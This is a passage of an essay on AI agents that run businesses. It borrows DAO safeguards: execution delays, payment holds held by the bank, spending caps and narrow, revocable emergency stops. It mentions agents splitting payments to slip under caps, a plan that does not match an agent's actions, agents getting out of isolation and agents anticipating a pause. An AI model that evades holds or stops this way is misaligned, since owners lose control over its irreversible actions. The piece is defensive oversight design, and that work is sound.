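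### Delay before execution

DAOs delay execution so that someone can check an approved action and cancel it before money moves. Madhwal and colleagues explain that people ask before the vote whether to authorize an action, and during the delay they check that the queued code matches what they authorized. A longer delay gives them more time but holds up urgent repairs.

The same reason applies to any agent action that nobody can undo. *TRUST* (2026) gives file deletions, financial transfers and changes to computer systems as examples, and would require agents to get approval from a network of auditors before sensitive operations. Holding Qwen's invoices for a few hours would have let Bottleneck's staff cancel them before anyone received one, if someone had checked the queue.

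The number of decisions is a bigger problem for agents than for DAOs. Uniswap can wait two days to change a fee, but a café can't wait that long to order milk. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take six hours and 40 minutes, so the agent would save the owner little time. Checking only the ten largest or least reversible actions would take 20 minutes. A spending limit that triggers a check should cover the day's total as well as single payments, or the agent could avoid it by splitting a large payment into small ones.

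A timelock holds the actual code that will run. An agent's description of its plan may not match what it does, so the bank or wallet should hold the payment itself until it is approved. An instruction to wait that is only in the agent's prompt is weaker, because the agent may forget it or pay another way. The agent also needs to see which payments are waiting. Otherwise Mona, which lost track of old orders, might have reordered goods while the first purchase was awaiting approval.

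### Narrow, revocable emergency power

DAOs give small groups emergency powers because votes are slow, and the better designs limit those powers to keep the group from becoming a rival centre of control. AI agents make the need for speed at least as great. But the reason for limiting emergency powers is different in a firm with a single owner, because the owner can already switch everything off and there are no members to protect from such a group.

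A narrow power is still useful to the café's owner because using it disrupts less of the café's work. Switching off the agent would also stop milk orders and staff messages, and an owner might hesitate to do that over one suspicious email. A control that blocked only new payments or outgoing messages would be easier to use early.

Just as voters in a DAO need to be able to revoke the guardians' power, the owner of an agent-run firm needs to be able to revoke the agent's. This is difficult if the agent has the private key to a wallet, as many agents on blockchains probably do. Stopping one running program is also not enough if copies of it have the same passwords, so the owner has to cancel the permissions that all the copies use.

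Unlike a smart contract, an AI agent might anticipate a pause. The published accounts of agent-run firms describe no agent evading its owner's attempt to stop it. But OpenAI's agents got around their isolation, so an owner should be able to stop an agent through the bank or the computer host, without the agent's cooperation. Madhwal and colleagues' warning that a pause does not undo past actions also applies to agents, since nobody can take back a false promise that a customer has already read.

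The original reasons for keeping emergency powers narrow would again apply in full if an AI-run institution had many owners or held customers' deposits. People who could replace its managing agent in an emergency might use that power to redirect the institution for their own benefit. Voters would then need to limit what those people could do and for how long, and be able to dismiss them. If agents sat on the emergency council, they should come from different operators and model families, following Törnberg's advice about reviewers.

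Nobody seems to have published a test of payment holds or emergency stops on agent-run firms. Researchers could run one using Törnberg's method. They would give identical agents identical simulated shops and divide the shops into four groups, with a payment hold, a narrow emergency stop, both or neither. Testers would try to trick the agents, and the researchers would compare the losses prevented with the sales lost to waiting. They could also check whether a payment hold prevents many losses without an emergency stop.
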